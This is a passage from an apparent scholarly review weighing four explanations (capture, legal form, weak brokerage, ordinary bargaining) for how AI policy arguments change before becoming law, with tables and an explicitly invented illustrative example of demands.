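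Powell and McKelvey (2024), in *AI policymaking as drama*, reflect on their own part in consultations on AI in the United Kingdom and Canada, and describe the expert's role as ambivalent. A consultation gives critical scholars a real opportunity to contribute to policy and public debate, but it also generates publicity that makes AI appear inevitable and sustains the hype. Scholars who take part add their reputations to the event even if officials ignore their submissions. Powell and McKelvey are reporting their experience and did not measure outcomes, but their account raises the possibility, which the trials of brokerage leave out, that governments may want contact with researchers more than they want the research.

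### Separating four explanations

There are four competing explanations for why arguments change on their way into legislation. Companies may capture the process. Drafters may be able to write only some demands as legal duties, as Lake's filtering thesis holds. Brokers may fail to bring the argument to the people who decide. Or legislators may hear the argument and trade it away in ordinary bargaining.

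| Explanation | Evidence that supports it | What the evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Industry's greater access; interviews on methods | Whether access changed the text |
| Legal form | Every group's vocabulary faded between the EU's White Paper and the Act | Who asked for omissions |
| Weak brokerage | Randomised trials in Congress and Brazil | Whether research survives negotiation |
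| Ordinary bargaining | Agencies cite comments and still reject them | Whether the bargain was fair |

Weak brokerage is the only one of these explanations that researchers have tested by experiment. The experiments show that officials may act differently once they encounter an argument that is new to them. Weak brokerage could therefore account for the AI personhood bills, on which hardly any experts spoke, but it can't explain why legislators removed a provision they had in front of them, such as the ban on manipulating users' engagement in California's chatbot bill.

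The large studies of text look only at words that are present, which makes it harder to separate capture from legal form. In Lake's data, the groups that stressed industry's concerns or innovation lost the most ground between the White Paper and the Act. This seems to count against capture, but a company that wants to be left alone succeeds when the law doesn't mention it, and a comparison of vocabulary counts that as a loss. The count of AI bills copied from model texts has the same limit, because it leaves out bills that a lobbyist stopped. Wei's interviewees feared weak or missing rules, which these methods detect least well.

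A better test would start with what people asked for, including requests to delete something. Suppose a researcher lists 200 demands about a set of AI bills, 100 from companies and 100 from advocacy groups. Half of each group's demands are specific enough for a drafter to write into law, and the rest are vague. The invented figures below show how many of each kind would succeed under the two explanations.

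| | Successes if capture decides | Successes if legal form decides |
|---|---|---|
| 50 specific demands from companies | 20 | 20 |
| 50 vague demands from companies | 20 | 5 |
| 50 specific demands from advocates | 5 | 20 |
| 50 vague demands from advocates | 5 | 5 |

In both columns, 50 demands succeed and companies do well with their specific ones. The explanations make different predictions only about companies' vague demands and advocates' specific ones, so the most informative cases are precise proposals from advocates that a drafter could easily have used. The European Parliament's proposed ban on emotion recognition at borders was one of these, and its removal is evidence against the legal-form explanation. One case can't show how often this happens, and no study has yet sorted a large number of demands by who made them and how specific they were.

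Even a result in the capture column could come from ordinary bargaining, because companies may have won by giving legislators good reasons in public. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom both Tran's and Wei's teams cite, warns that a rule can match one group's preferences without this proving capture. Studies of American rulemaking also disagree about how much interest groups obtain. Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while computer analyses of many comments have found at best weak associations between what commenters request and what the rules contain.

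A researcher trying to tell a bargain from capture would need to know what reasons the legislators heard, whether they gave reasons for the change, and whether people on the losing side had a chance to answer. Those facts are on record for Newsom's veto of SB 1047 but not for the trilogue that removed the border ban, and a program that reads only the finished texts cannot recover them.
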